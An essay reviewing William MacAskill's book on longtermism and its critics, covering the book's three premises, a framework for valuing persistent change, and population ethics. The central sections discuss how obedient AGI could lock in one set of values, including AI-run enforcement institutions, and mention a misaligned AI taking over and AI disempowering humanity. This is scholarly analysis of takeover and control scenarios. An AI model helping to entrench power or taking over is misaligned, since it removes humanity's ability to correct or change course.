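# William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future: the case for longtermism and the risk that AI fixes values permanently

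## The book's argument for putting the long-term future first

William MacAskill, a Scottish moral philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022. In it he defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. "Long-term" here means thousands or millions of years, and the British edition is subtitled *A Million-Year View*. MacAskill is a leading figure in effective altruism, a research field and social movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others. He used to think this meant focusing on the global poor, until others persuaded him to look much further ahead.

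MacAskill wrote the book for general readers. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill (2022) hoped it would change how people think about future generations, as Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* changed how many people think about animals. He also wanted researchers to get something out of it. The book contains a good deal of history and little technical philosophy. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal *Utilitas*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) found it a joy to read but worried that lay readers would be convinced without knowing where the argument is weak.

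The ten chapters build on one another. Chapter 1 gives the moral case for longtermism, and chapter 2 gives a method for judging how much an event matters over the very long run. Chapter 3 covers how values have changed in the past, with the abolition of slavery as the main example. Chapter 4 covers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to perform as wide a range of tasks as a human, might fix one set of values more or less permanently. Chapters 5 to 7 cover extinction, the collapse of civilisation and technological stagnation. All of this supports the claim that people today can change the far future. Chapters 8 and 9 are about whether it would be good for that future to happen at all, which depends on whether creating happy people is good and whether future people will be happy. In chapter 10, MacAskill advises readers to do what looks good on almost any view, keep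 options open and learn more.

### Three premises

MacAskill reduces the case to three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He considers these simple and not particularly controversial, but thinks taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution".

For the premise that future people count, he imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. It shatters, and if he leaves the pieces there a child will later cut herself on them. It makes no difference, he argues, whether she does so in a week, a decade or a century, because the harm is the same. He does not ask for equal treatment across time. People have special ties to their families and fellow citizens, and they owe something to those who have benefited them, and both are reasons to favour the living. His claim is only that future people matter significantly. (The child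 on the trail will exist whatever the hiker does, whereas most people of the far future are merely possible, a difference that matters a great deal in chapter 8.)

To support the premise about numbers, MacAskill estimates how many people are still to come. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasts as long and its population stays the same, he estimates that there will be eighty trillion future people, or ten thousand for each person now alive. The remaining 700,000 years equal ten thousand lifetimes of seventy years, with eight billion people in each. The Earth should stay habitable for much longer, perhaps five hundred million years. If humanity lasts that long, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) puts the total at about 50 quadrillion people in *Book Review: What We Owe The Future*.

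Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so MacAskill weights each one by its probability. A 10 per cent chance of lasting five hundred million years adds fifty million years to humanity's life expectancy. He also points out that the population could grow by far more than it could shrink. It can fall by eight billion at most, but a world as crowded as the Netherlands would hold seventy billion.

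The exact number of future people matters little to the argument, as long as it is far larger than the number alive today. But the argument also assumes that very long futures have a real chance of happening, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. If humanity faced a hypothetical 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it could expect only about ten more centuries and a little over a hundred billion more people. The enormous population estimates depend on futures in which the risk falls to a low level and stays there.

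The remaining premise is that we can affect the long-term future. We can extend civilisation's lifespan, which MacAskill calls civilisational safeguarding, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. Or we can bring about a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good civilisation is while it survives.

Some of our effects on the distant future are predictable. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will stay in the air for hundreds of thousands of years, and on a medium-low emissions path, sea level will be ten to twenty metres higher in ten thousand years. Successful attempts to influence the distant future are harder to find. One of MacAskill's examples is Benjamin Franklin, who in 1790 left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for up to two centuries. The money grew into millions of dollars, but two centuries is very short compared with the timescale of the population figures.

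MacAskill's better argument is that the present is unusual. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, far faster than in any earlier age. Even at 2 per cent, it would be 10^86 times larger in ten thousand years, and there are fewer than 10^67 atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. So change at this pace has to stop fairly soon compared with the lifespan of a species. He compares civilisation to a ball rolling fast over rugged ground. While the ball is moving, a small push can decide which valley it ends up in.

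### Significance, persistence and contingency

Chapter 2 gives three measures for judging whether an event matters when it brings about some state of affairs, such as the acceptance of a moral norm. Significance is the value the state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time in which it would not have existed without the event.

A companion report, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turns this into algebra. Let V be the total value that the state of affairs contributes and T its duration, given the event, and let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event makes to each. Then:

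Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiply the three and everything cancels except ΔV, the value that the event adds.

On this definition, significance is the average value over only the extra time that the event adds. In the report's example, something is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have been present in the middle two anyway, so the event adds the first and the last. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Multiplying the three gives 9, the same as adding 1 and 8 directly. Averaging over all four periods would make the product 7.5, which is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues also sketch a version in which contingency is a share of value instead of time, and the two versions agree whenever the yearly value is constant.

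Suppose, with invented figures, that a norm adds 1 unit of value a year for as long as it lasts. In the first case, a campaign establishes the norm, which lasts 10,000 years. Without the campaign, the norm would have arrived 300 years later and ended on the same date. Contingency is 300 divided by 10,000, or 0.03, and the campaign is worth 300 units. In the second case, the choice is permanent or nearly so. The norm lasts a million years if the campaign succeeds, and a worthless rival lasts the same million years if it fails. Contingency is 1, and the campaign is worth a million units.

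| Invented case | Significance | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm lasts 10,000 years, would have come 300 years later | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 300 |
| Norm lasts a million years, would have come 300 years later | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| Norm lasts a million years and keeps out an equally lasting rival | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The argument depends mostly on permanence, but a lasting change is worth far more when failure would have been permanent too. A norm that lasts a million years but would have arrived anyway still counts for only 300 years, because the longer duration lowers contingency by as much as it raises persistence. This is why the book gives so much space to value lock-in, an event after which a single value system persists for an extremely long time. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value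 of humanity as a curve over time and measures an action's worth by the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it. Bringing a good thing forward adds a small area, while a change that keeps the curves apart permanently adds a much larger one.

Uncertainty makes the effect stronger. If the permanent case has a 1 per cent chance and the 10,000-year case a 99 per cent chance, the campaign's expected value is 10,297 units, of which 10,000 come from the permanent case. MacAskill and colleagues warn against averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages, which here would give about 790 units. So a longtermist estimate can depend almost entirely on a small probability that nobody has a good way to measure.

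Historical examples offer little help with measuring contingency. MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early campaigners. Plant doubts this, since in other rights movements many people seem to have had the same ideas at about the same time. Plant generously supposes that the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner. That would be a great achievement, but its contingency over a million years would be only 0.0003. Alexander is also sure that the campaigners made slavery end sooner, but not that it would otherwise have survived to the present day. If these doubts are justified, MacAskill has no clear case of anyone doing what he wants his readers to do, and he has to show that something is different now.

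MacAskill's answer is partly AGI, and Plant suspects special pleading, since people always think their own time is special. Plant adds that MacAskill has written a paper against the idea that we live at the "hinge of history". MacAskill responds in an endnote to the book that he was arguing in the paper against this being the *most* influential time ever, and that he still finds the case for its being an enormously influential time very strong. The two positions are consistent, but the third premise still depends heavily on one technology.

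### Whether the premises add up to a priority

Plant makes a more basic objection, that the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. He applies the same reasoning to philosophers, who matter, could be numerous, and have lives we can improve. Nobody would infer that improving the lives of philosophers is a key moral priority. The same substitution works for almost any group, and if everything is a key priority, the phrase means nothing. MacAskill does not define it or compare longtermism with an obvious competitor such as global poverty.

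Unlike philosophers, future people could outnumber the living by ten thousand to one, but numbers alone cannot close the gap in the argument, because a huge population may be very hard to help. The argument also needs the premise that some feasible actions improve the far future by enough to compete with the best uses of the same money and effort today. In the companion report, MacAskill and colleagues make room for this premise by fitting their three factors (significance, persistence and contingency) into Holden Karnofsky's scheme for ranking the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good progress would do, tractability is how easy progress is, and neglectedness is how little work others already do. The three factors help determine only importance, so pursuing a change worth a million units of value might still be a poor use of anyone's time.

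In a comment under Alexander's (2022) post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill distinguishes longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be *a* key priority, from strong longtermism, the view that it should be *the* key priority. The book defends the weaker claim, in which he has more confidence. That claim needs only a modest premise about cost, and the chapters on extinction, collapse and AI contain a good deal of evidence for one. But this premise, which a sceptic would most want to argue about, is not among the three that MacAskill calls the case in a nutshell.

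### Whether it changes what anyone should do

Even if the argument succeeds, it may not change most people's priorities. Plant reviews the book's list of issues (AGI, pandemics, wars, liberal institutions) and finds that people already have reason to care about all of them. GPT-4 came out between the book and his review, and by then AGI seemed to him a very present concern. He thinks new research fields in longtermism and AI safety hardly amount to a moral revolution.

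Alexander put the point more rudely in a post written before the book came out. He quoted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If that is right, he wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill any reader under about fifty, along with everyone they know, and such a reader doesn't need a theory about the year 30,000 to care about the risk. He allowed that long-term reasoning could matter for some work, such as slightly raising economic growth for centuries or slowly improving civilisation's values, but he rarely saw longtermists doing such work except for its nearer effects.

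Alexander also built a case in which the two outlooks disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of stopping a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth a hundred million lives, so someone who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist also counts all the generations who would never be born, and so chooses to try to stop the war. Alexander admitted that he had rigged the numbers to get this result and that real donors almost never face such a choice.

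According to Alexander's review, the forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed, replying that the two outlooks sometimes lead to different conclusions and that longtermism is needed to put existential-risk charities *robustly* first. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Alexander was not convinced, because even when Lifland left out future people, he found AI risk to be the most cost-effective cause, with only animal welfare close. To put existential risk robustly first, Alexander thought, it was enough to add the common-sense view that human extinction would be extra bad. He added that MacAskill must side with Lifland, or there would have been no reason to write the book, but said he could not find in it the questions on which the two outlooks give different answers.

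Alexander's own figures show why the word "robustly" matters. In the earlier post he estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 present lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore pay at most $30 million for that chance. If we also count MacAskill's eighty trillion future people, and assume that preventing this one catastrophe secures their existence, the same chance is worth eighty million lives. A longtermist should be willing to pay far more for it before switching to malaria nets. Alexander believed that $30 million would reduce the risk by much more than one in a million, in which case both donors would fund the same work. But their agreement depends on the price, which tends to rise as donors use up the cheapest opportunities.

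In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, governments should already spend much more on preventing catastrophes, whether or not they accept longtermism. A prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and they think no democratic government can adopt that as its guide. So Plant and Alexander seem to be right that longtermism adds little for a state that spends too little on prevention. It would start to matter only for sacrifices greater than those MacAskill asks of his readers.

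MacAskill thinks the agreement between the two outlooks is fragile. In his comment to Alexander, he wrote that it could easily end as more money goes into existential-risk work or as the evidence changes, and that he would rather promote the goal than one of the means to it. Some of his examples do not involve price. People who care only about the present generation might decide that AI's danger is small compared with what it could do for them, and try to speed it up. People who came to the subject through fear of extinction may see nothing left to do once AI reliably obeys its makers, even if the makers use it to lock in bad values. MacAskill estimates that this failure takes away a large share of the future's expected value.

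## How AI could make one set of values permanent

In chapters 3 and 4, MacAskill explains how AI that reliably obeys its makers could lock in bad values. He argues that a society's values depend partly on chance and, once established, can stay entrenched for a very long time. He adds that no set of values has yet become dominant worldwide, but AGI could let one do so and remain dominant for as long as civilisation lasts.

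### Abolition and Confucianism

MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery to show the role of chance in history. He relies on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who finds it unsurprising that enslaved people resisted throughout history. It is harder to explain why people who benefited from slavery attacked it, and why a campaign against it succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and in no earlier slave society. MacAskill attributes this partly to a fairly small group of Quakers, most strikingly the eccentric Benjamin Lay. If so few people had so much influence, history could easily have gone differently.

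The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to moral change and says little about revolution, war and payments to slave owners. The Haitian revolution appears mainly in the endnotes, and Schliesser cannot recall any mention of the American Civil War. MacAskill does say that a full history would cover the resistance of enslaved people and the work of campaigners such as Frederick Douglass. Schliesser's objection weakens the lesson for activists more than the claim that abolition depended on chance. Wars and revolutions can go either way, so if abolition depended on them, it was no less a matter of chance.

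Plant questions how contingent abolition was. He thinks that without a movement of this kind, the change it brought about would typically have come some decades later. Even if he is right, and slavery would have ended a few generations later without the Quakers, that later abolition would still have required a society whose values could change. If a slave-owning empire had been able to fix its values in 1700, slavery there would never have ended. MacAskill could therefore accept Plant's history and keep his conclusion, but his argument would then depend almost entirely on whether anyone could really stop values from changing.

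MacAskill's main example of entrenchment is Confucianism, which, according to A Happier World's video on value lock-in, encouraged respect for parents and obedience to authority. During the Hundred Schools of Thought period, which ended in the third century BC, Confucians competed with Legalists, Daoists, Mohists and others. The Qin dynasty, which unified China in 221 BC, favoured Legalism, a doctrine of strict state control, and suppressed the other schools, but it fell after fifteen years. The Han dynasty then made Confucianism the official ideology, and it remained dominant for most of the time until the empire ended in 1912. Candidates for office eventually sat examinations on Confucian texts, so the people with the most power to change the doctrine had risen by mastering it. MacAskill writes that by the Song dynasty (960–1279), ideological change was still possible but much harder.

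Elsewhere, rulers killed people who held rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Cultures also spread by attracting immigrants, coping better with new environments or having more children. But no culture's dominance has been permanently secure. Confucianism changed a great deal over two thousand years and then lost its official position. The historical cases support persistence over thousands of years, but MacAskill's argument requires values to persist for millions.

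MacAskill's argument also requires values to be malleable now, and he compares the present to a worldwide Hundred Schools of Thought. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is, and that elsewhere in the book he describes a homogeneous world with a single global culture. Schliesser also points out that historians call much of the Hundred Schools era the Warring States period. Ideas multiplied when there was no empire, so he argues that anyone who values that variety should ask which institutions prevent empires. He thinks MacAskill neglects this question.

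Schliesser seems right that the book does not establish that our time is unusually malleable. But the argument requires only that no single value system controls the world today, as the rivalry between the United States and China shows, and that some new development might soon allow one to do so.

### What AGI would change

People have never been able to pass on their values exactly. Children disagree with their parents, and officials reinterpret the founders of their state. An AGI, however, would be software. Its owners could copy it exactly, back it up in many places, and move it to new machines when the old ones wear out, so its goals could outlast any particular computer. This is why MacAskill calls AGI agents potentially immortal.

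MacAskill describes several ways people could use this technology to make their values permanent. They could build AGI agents with goals close to their own to act on their behalf. They could hard-code a goal by specifying carefully what the future should look like and making sure an AGI aims at it. Or they could upload themselves, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. An uploaded ruler could make backups and copies as easily as an AGI could.

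Copying does not remove competing value systems, so one value system also has to become dominant to be permanent. MacAskill thinks conquest may well be the most likely way this would happen. The conqueror could be a company rather than a state, since AGI might give a company the kind of power last held by the East India Company, which in effect ruled large areas of India. Once no competing value systems are left, one of the main causes of change in values disappears.

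In this scenario, the AI does exactly what its makers want, though a misaligned AI that took over could also fix values permanently. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the danger of takeover but also gives a would-be dictator a better tool.

MacAskill draws on a more technical paper, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022, updated in 2025), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They divide the problem of locking in values into preserving a specification of them, carrying it out faithfully, and preventing disruption. Preservation is the easiest part, because digital storage with error correction and many copies can keep information intact for as long as someone maintains it. The specification could be very detailed and even include a whole digital mind that later generations can question.

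In his recap for the research organisation Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill asks how a single dominant power might make a constitution permanent. That power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would build every military and police AI to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI in disputes about its meaning, and to stop anyone from building disloyal AIs. It would also store copies of the original AGI in several locations. Because working AIs learn and may drift, it would regularly reload the original to check on them.

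Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. They mostly argue that this is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. They also assume that engineers can make AGI faithfully pursue a chosen goal, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set the institution up and enable it to defend itself. Schliesser focuses on this last condition. He says the danger depends on something close to world peace, at a time when climate change is putting the great powers under increasing stress.

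This is a good objection to lock-in by friendly agreement, but one side could also gain most of the world's power by beating its rivals. MacAskill adds in the Forethought essay that a country could use the same methods at home and become dominant later, or that two rivals could build their AIs to enforce a treaty between them. None of these routes requires general goodwill, though the treaty would require each side to verify the real goals of the other's AIs.

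### Immortality is not enough

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, agrees with most of the book but not with its argument about value lock-in. He denies that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but people keep changing it, and it "consistently rots". He also denies that immortality leads to a takeover. Biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time.

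Reloading the original partly answers the point about stability. A city has no perfect copy of its founders to consult, and software degrades largely because everything around it changes while nobody maintains it. But a faithful copy may still have to judge things its makers never imagined. A copy of Madison would have to decide whether an uploaded mind may vote, and an exact record of what he believed in 1787 might not settle the matter. The procedure could preserve a starting point and a way of reasoning from it, which may be enough to exclude most other values but would not fix every detail of a society.

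The book has a harder time showing how a takeover could happen. Hanson finds only one scenario in it that seems even remotely able to produce one. In that scenario, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson has long been sceptical of such sudden leaps. MacAskill says that slower scenarios with many AIs are dangerous too, but according to Hanson he does not try to show how they would lead to permanent rule. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. This correction does little to weaken MacAskill's case, because a billion years is a thousand times longer than the million years in his subtitle.

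### Keeping values open

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or settling other star systems. In the meantime, he wants a morally exploratory world. He would protect free speech, encourage migration and political experiments such as charter cities, and prevent smaller lock-ins that close off options. He writes that it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, and to do so openly. If everyone knew that nobody could lock in their values, people would have less reason to race for AGI, skimp on safety or resort to force.

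These proposals lead to what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, in which humanity has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Without protection for free debate, a movement that gains power can end it. And if competition between cultures is unrestrained, the winners may be the ideologies best at building military power and suppressing the rest, whether or not they are good. He suggests, for example, that international norms or laws should stop any country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market.

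Hanson thinks the central powers MacAskill needs to restrain open competition could themselves make one set of values permanent. Those powers would have to limit rivalry between nations and protect centuries of reflection, and Hanson expects values to converge much faster under them than under competition. He says MacAskill conflates two processes, the takeover of the world by an immortal power and the gradual victory of the "fittest" values in open competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

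I think the worry about central powers is the most damaging objection to the remedies. A body that could stop every government and company from using AGI to dominate the world would need much of the same power as Finnveden and colleagues' institution. MacAskill does not explain how to make such a body strong enough to keep the peace but too weak to rule. Several powers that check one another might be safer, which is close to what Schliesser found in the Warring States, but they might also go to war.

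Consent is another difficulty. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, accepts that MacAskill means well, but says he presumes to legislate for humanity when neither living nor future people have given him the authority. MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values, but for Schliesser, taking moral disagreement seriously also means tolerating close-minded and morally cautious people, some of whom will find MacAskill's ends repugnant and resist them. People who are sure they already know how to live have little reason to join a reflection lasting centuries, and MacAskill does not say what should happen if they refuse.

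In *The Weight of Forever*, the independent philosopher Peter Wolfendale objects to treating the reflection as a gap year, after which humanity settles down with the values it has chosen. For Kant, by contrast, enlightenment was a lasting openness in which each generation may break with the last. Wolfendale thinks that asking what makes life worth living is part of living well, so he sees the real risk of AGI as locking in any values at all, even good ones.

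The book partly supports this reading, since MacAskill lists locking in values among the things that might follow the reflection. But he also says that removing the risk entirely would be better. In his review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Joshua Stein takes the book's message to be that we should keep possibilities open for future people, who will probably understand more than we do. The two readings call for different institutions, because a reflection meant to end in a decision needs some way of recognising when people have found the right answer, while one meant to continue forever needs lasting protection from everyone who thinks they have already found it.

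### The 2025 restatement

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues against critics who think that the effects of anything we do, apart from causing or preventing extinction, will "wash out" over a long enough time. He looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise, have effects lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He prefers the term "path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, and one of the cases he most wants to include is a ruling group that could change its mind but never will.

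MacAskill also uses a definition from Finnveden and colleagues, under which a feature of the world is locked in once uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out has fallen sharply. Society can still change after that. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, its system of government might change beyond recognition, but which country had become dominant could still matter a million years later.

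One objection is that history has always been in flux. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in a slot. The analogy shows only that flux can end. He thinks it will end because technology developed with the help of AGI could, within years or decades, remove most of the limits on rulers' power to make their values last. Until now, rulers have always died, have never been able to determine their successors' values, and have had to cope with inventions, disasters, rebels and foreign enemies.

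Some mechanisms go well beyond the book's AGI-run institutions and immortal rulers. Most future beings will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. Even without a dictator, a generation that designed its successors to share its morals might end the progress that happens when the young replace the old. People may also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of their faith for ever, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their moral convictions unshakeable.

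Values could also last because there would be less to disrupt them. A civilisation that has discovered nearly everything will face no more upheavals from new inventions. If defence becomes much easier than attack, the existing distribution of power could last without anyone ruling the world. MacAskill thinks this might happen with space settlement. If star systems are easy to defend, those who claim them first could keep them indefinitely.

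This gives MacAskill a partial answer to Hanson, who took the book's AGI scenario to depend on a single power imposing its will everywhere. The answer is among the most speculative parts of the essay. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them, and nobody knows whether defences between stars would eventually fail too. To explain takeover itself, he relies on an intelligence explosion, and Hanson would dispute his claim that capabilities would then grow so fast that even a small lead would soon become decisive.

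MacAskill's most useful addition is the idea of *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose a world government can secure its power for only ten years. In that time it develops the means to stay for another twenty, and in those twenty it prepares for forty more. By continuing this way, it makes its rule permanent, even though nobody had the technology to do so at the start.

Some invented figures illustrate what this requires. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the 90 per cent chance instead applies to periods that double in length, starting with a decade, the regime has a 48 per cent chance of surviving the seven periods that make up 1,270 years. Its chance of survival still shrinks towards zero as the periods add up. If the risk of failure also halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and so on, the regime has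 about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. So a regime reaches escape velocity only if it keeps getting safer as well as planning further ahead. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this, such as better forecasting and fewer surprises, but doesn't estimate how fast the risk would fall.

He thinks the American founders may already have done something similar. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AGI-run institutions, the founders will have steered the very long-term future. The example makes the present look less special, because people in the eighteenth century would also have influenced the outcome. This weakens Plant's charge of special pleading but does not remove it, since the founders would have succeeded only because AGI arrived later.

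In the Forethought essay, MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave AGI, on one definition, a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This is a bolder claim than it may sound, because it attributes at least a sixth of the total variance to events such as a concentration of power or the first division of space. He therefore expects about two thirds of the variance to remain in 2100, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the course of history is about to be fixed.

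Escape velocity also affects the remedies. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that short periods of reflection could extend into longer ones in the same way, so humanity would not have to agree at the start to reflect for centuries. The measures in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the 2025 essay belongs, include preventing autocracy after AGI, slowing the intelligence explosion and making commitments explicitly temporary. An expiry date would be a sensible safeguard against Hanson's central powers if they could be trusted to honour it, but the government in MacAskill's own example starts with only ten years and uses them to gain more.

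## Whether survival or quality matters more

Preventing a bad lock-in is a trajectory change. Longtermists could instead spend the same money and effort on reducing the risk of extinction, and the choice depends on two questions, which MacAskill discusses in chapters 8 and 9. One is whether creating happy people is good. If it isn't, extinction would be terrible for the billions of people it killed, but the absence of trillions of future people would be no further loss. The other is whether the future will be good. If most future lives will be miserable, prolonging civilisation does harm. If they will be pleasant but far worse than they could have been, improving them may matter more than making sure they happen.

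### Whether it is good to create happy people

In chapter 8, MacAskill argues against the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating a happy person is in itself neither good nor bad. This question is part of population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

In *Book Review*, Alexander retells MacAskill's argument with an example about children. Most people agree that it is wrong to have a child who will spend their whole life in constant pain. If the child's condition were milder and milder, at some point having the child would be exactly neutral. Having a healthy child is better than having a child with this mild condition, which is why doctors tell pregnant women to correct a vitamin deficiency. Having a healthy child is therefore better than neutral, so it must be good.

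The same reasoning works against the view that all happy lives are neutral. If having a child with a mild condition and having a healthy child are each exactly as good as having no child, then the two choices are equally good, which hardly anyone believes.

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a 2022 *Boston Review* essay, the philosopher Kieran Setiya says that MacAskill's moral revolution rests on contentious claims in population ethics. He replies that "neutral" need not mean "exactly as good". Being a philosopher may be on a par with being a poet, with neither better than the other, but a philosopher would still prefer higher pay. Similarly, having a healthy child and having a less healthy one could each be on a par with having none, even though having the healthy child is better than having the less healthy one.

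This makes the intuition consistent, but it has a drawback. Suppose, with invented figures, that a childless couple each have a wellbeing of 10. On Setiya's view, if they stay at 10 and have a child with a wellbeing of 40, the outcome is on a par with remaining childless. If they drop to 9 and the child has a wellbeing of 60, this second outcome is better than the first, because the child gains far more than the parents lose. So the second outcome cannot be worse than remaining childless, even though the parents are worse off and the child's existence was supposed to count for nothing.

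*Puzzles for Everyone*, a reply to Setiya, raises further objections to neutrality about new lives. If new happy lives add nothing, utopia is no better than a barren rock, and a good enough party for people now alive could make up for human extinction. By the same reasoning, a party in Cleopatra's time could have made up for the loss of everyone born since. The reply also points out that people are not neutral about adding good years to their own lives. In a comment, one reader answers that people who are neutral about new lives can still want humanity to continue, since science, art and institutions would lose much of their meaning if civilisation were about to end. But this reason depends on what people want now, and the eighty trillion people who might follow do not make it any stronger.

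Some philosophers accept neutrality even about extinction. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, responds to Jeff McMahan's intuition that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts compares a world where humanity survives with one where it dies out. The same present people live in both, but future people exist only in the first. Roberts thinks morality is neutral about whether to produce an additional child, though not about many other things.

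### The non-identity problem

Plant objects that most people of the far future are merely possible, unlike the child on the trail. He asks how anyone can benefit or harm a person who doesn't exist, such as James Bond.

Plant also thinks the non-identity problem undermines MacAskill's third premise, that we can make future people's lives go better. Small changes in when people meet and conceive lead to different children, so any large policy changes who will exist. Suppose Angela will live under one policy, and under another Bob will live instead and be happier than she would have been. The second policy does not help Angela, because she never exists. Plant thinks it doesn't help Bob either, because existing is never better for a person than not existing. MacAskill answers that creating Bob is better for the world, even though it is better for nobody in particular.

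Setiya's version of neutrality removes most of the longtermist reason to prevent extinction, but if it is better to create Bob than Angela, improving the trajectory is as valuable as before. Plant's argument undermines both priorities. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, nobody has reason to prefer a flourishing distant future to a mediocre one. The same reasoning would excuse a climate policy that left people in three centuries much poorer, as long as their lives were worth living and other people would have existed under a better policy. Few people accept that conclusion, which is a strong reason to side with MacAskill about Angela and Bob.

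### The repugnant conclusion

MacAskill's alternative to neutrality is close to the total view, which holds that an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it. On this view, adding a happy life makes the world better. Alexander illustrates the consequences using a scale on which 100 is the happiest possible life and 0 is a life no better or worse than not existing.

| World | Population | Total wellbeing |
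|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion at 100 | 500 billion |
| B | 5 billion at 100 and 5 billion at 80 | 900 billion |
| C | 10 billion at 95 | 950 billion |

World B seems better than World A because it adds five billion happy people without making anyone else worse off. World C seems better than World B because everyone in it is equally well off and the average is higher. Repeating the two steps gives 20 billion people at 90, then 40 billion at 85, and eventually an immense population whose lives are barely worth living. The repugnant conclusion is that this population is better than World A. Alexander stops at a trillion people at 0.01, but their wellbeing adds up to only 10 billion. On the total view, it would take more than 50 trillion of them to beat World A.

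MacAskill accepts the result, though he finds it unintuitive. He and twenty-eight other philosophers signed a statement that a theory's implying it is not a decisive reason to reject the theory. He also suggests that a life just above zero may be less grim than it sounds, because many people whose lives are worse than nothing stay alive for other reasons. Plant worries that the statement will make readers think philosophers grudgingly agree on the total view, when many still think it isn't worth considering.

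Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show that no theory can avoid the conclusion without giving up some other principle. For example, someone might hold that new people improve the world if and only if they raise average wellbeing. But then, if five billion people are in hell with a wellbeing of −100, adding five billion more at −90 makes the world better.

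MacAskill's own position differs slightly from the total view. Because he is uncertain which theory is right, he adopts a low but positive critical level, so a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some small amount. If the level is 1 on Alexander's scale, a life at 0.01 counts as −0.99, and no number of such lives can outweigh World A. But enough lives at 1.01 still can, so a version of the repugnant conclusion still holds for lives just above the critical level. The critical level also creates a new problem, because it can make creating one miserable person better than creating a hundred mildly happy ones. One person at −10 counts as −11, while a hundred people at 0.5 count as −50 in total.

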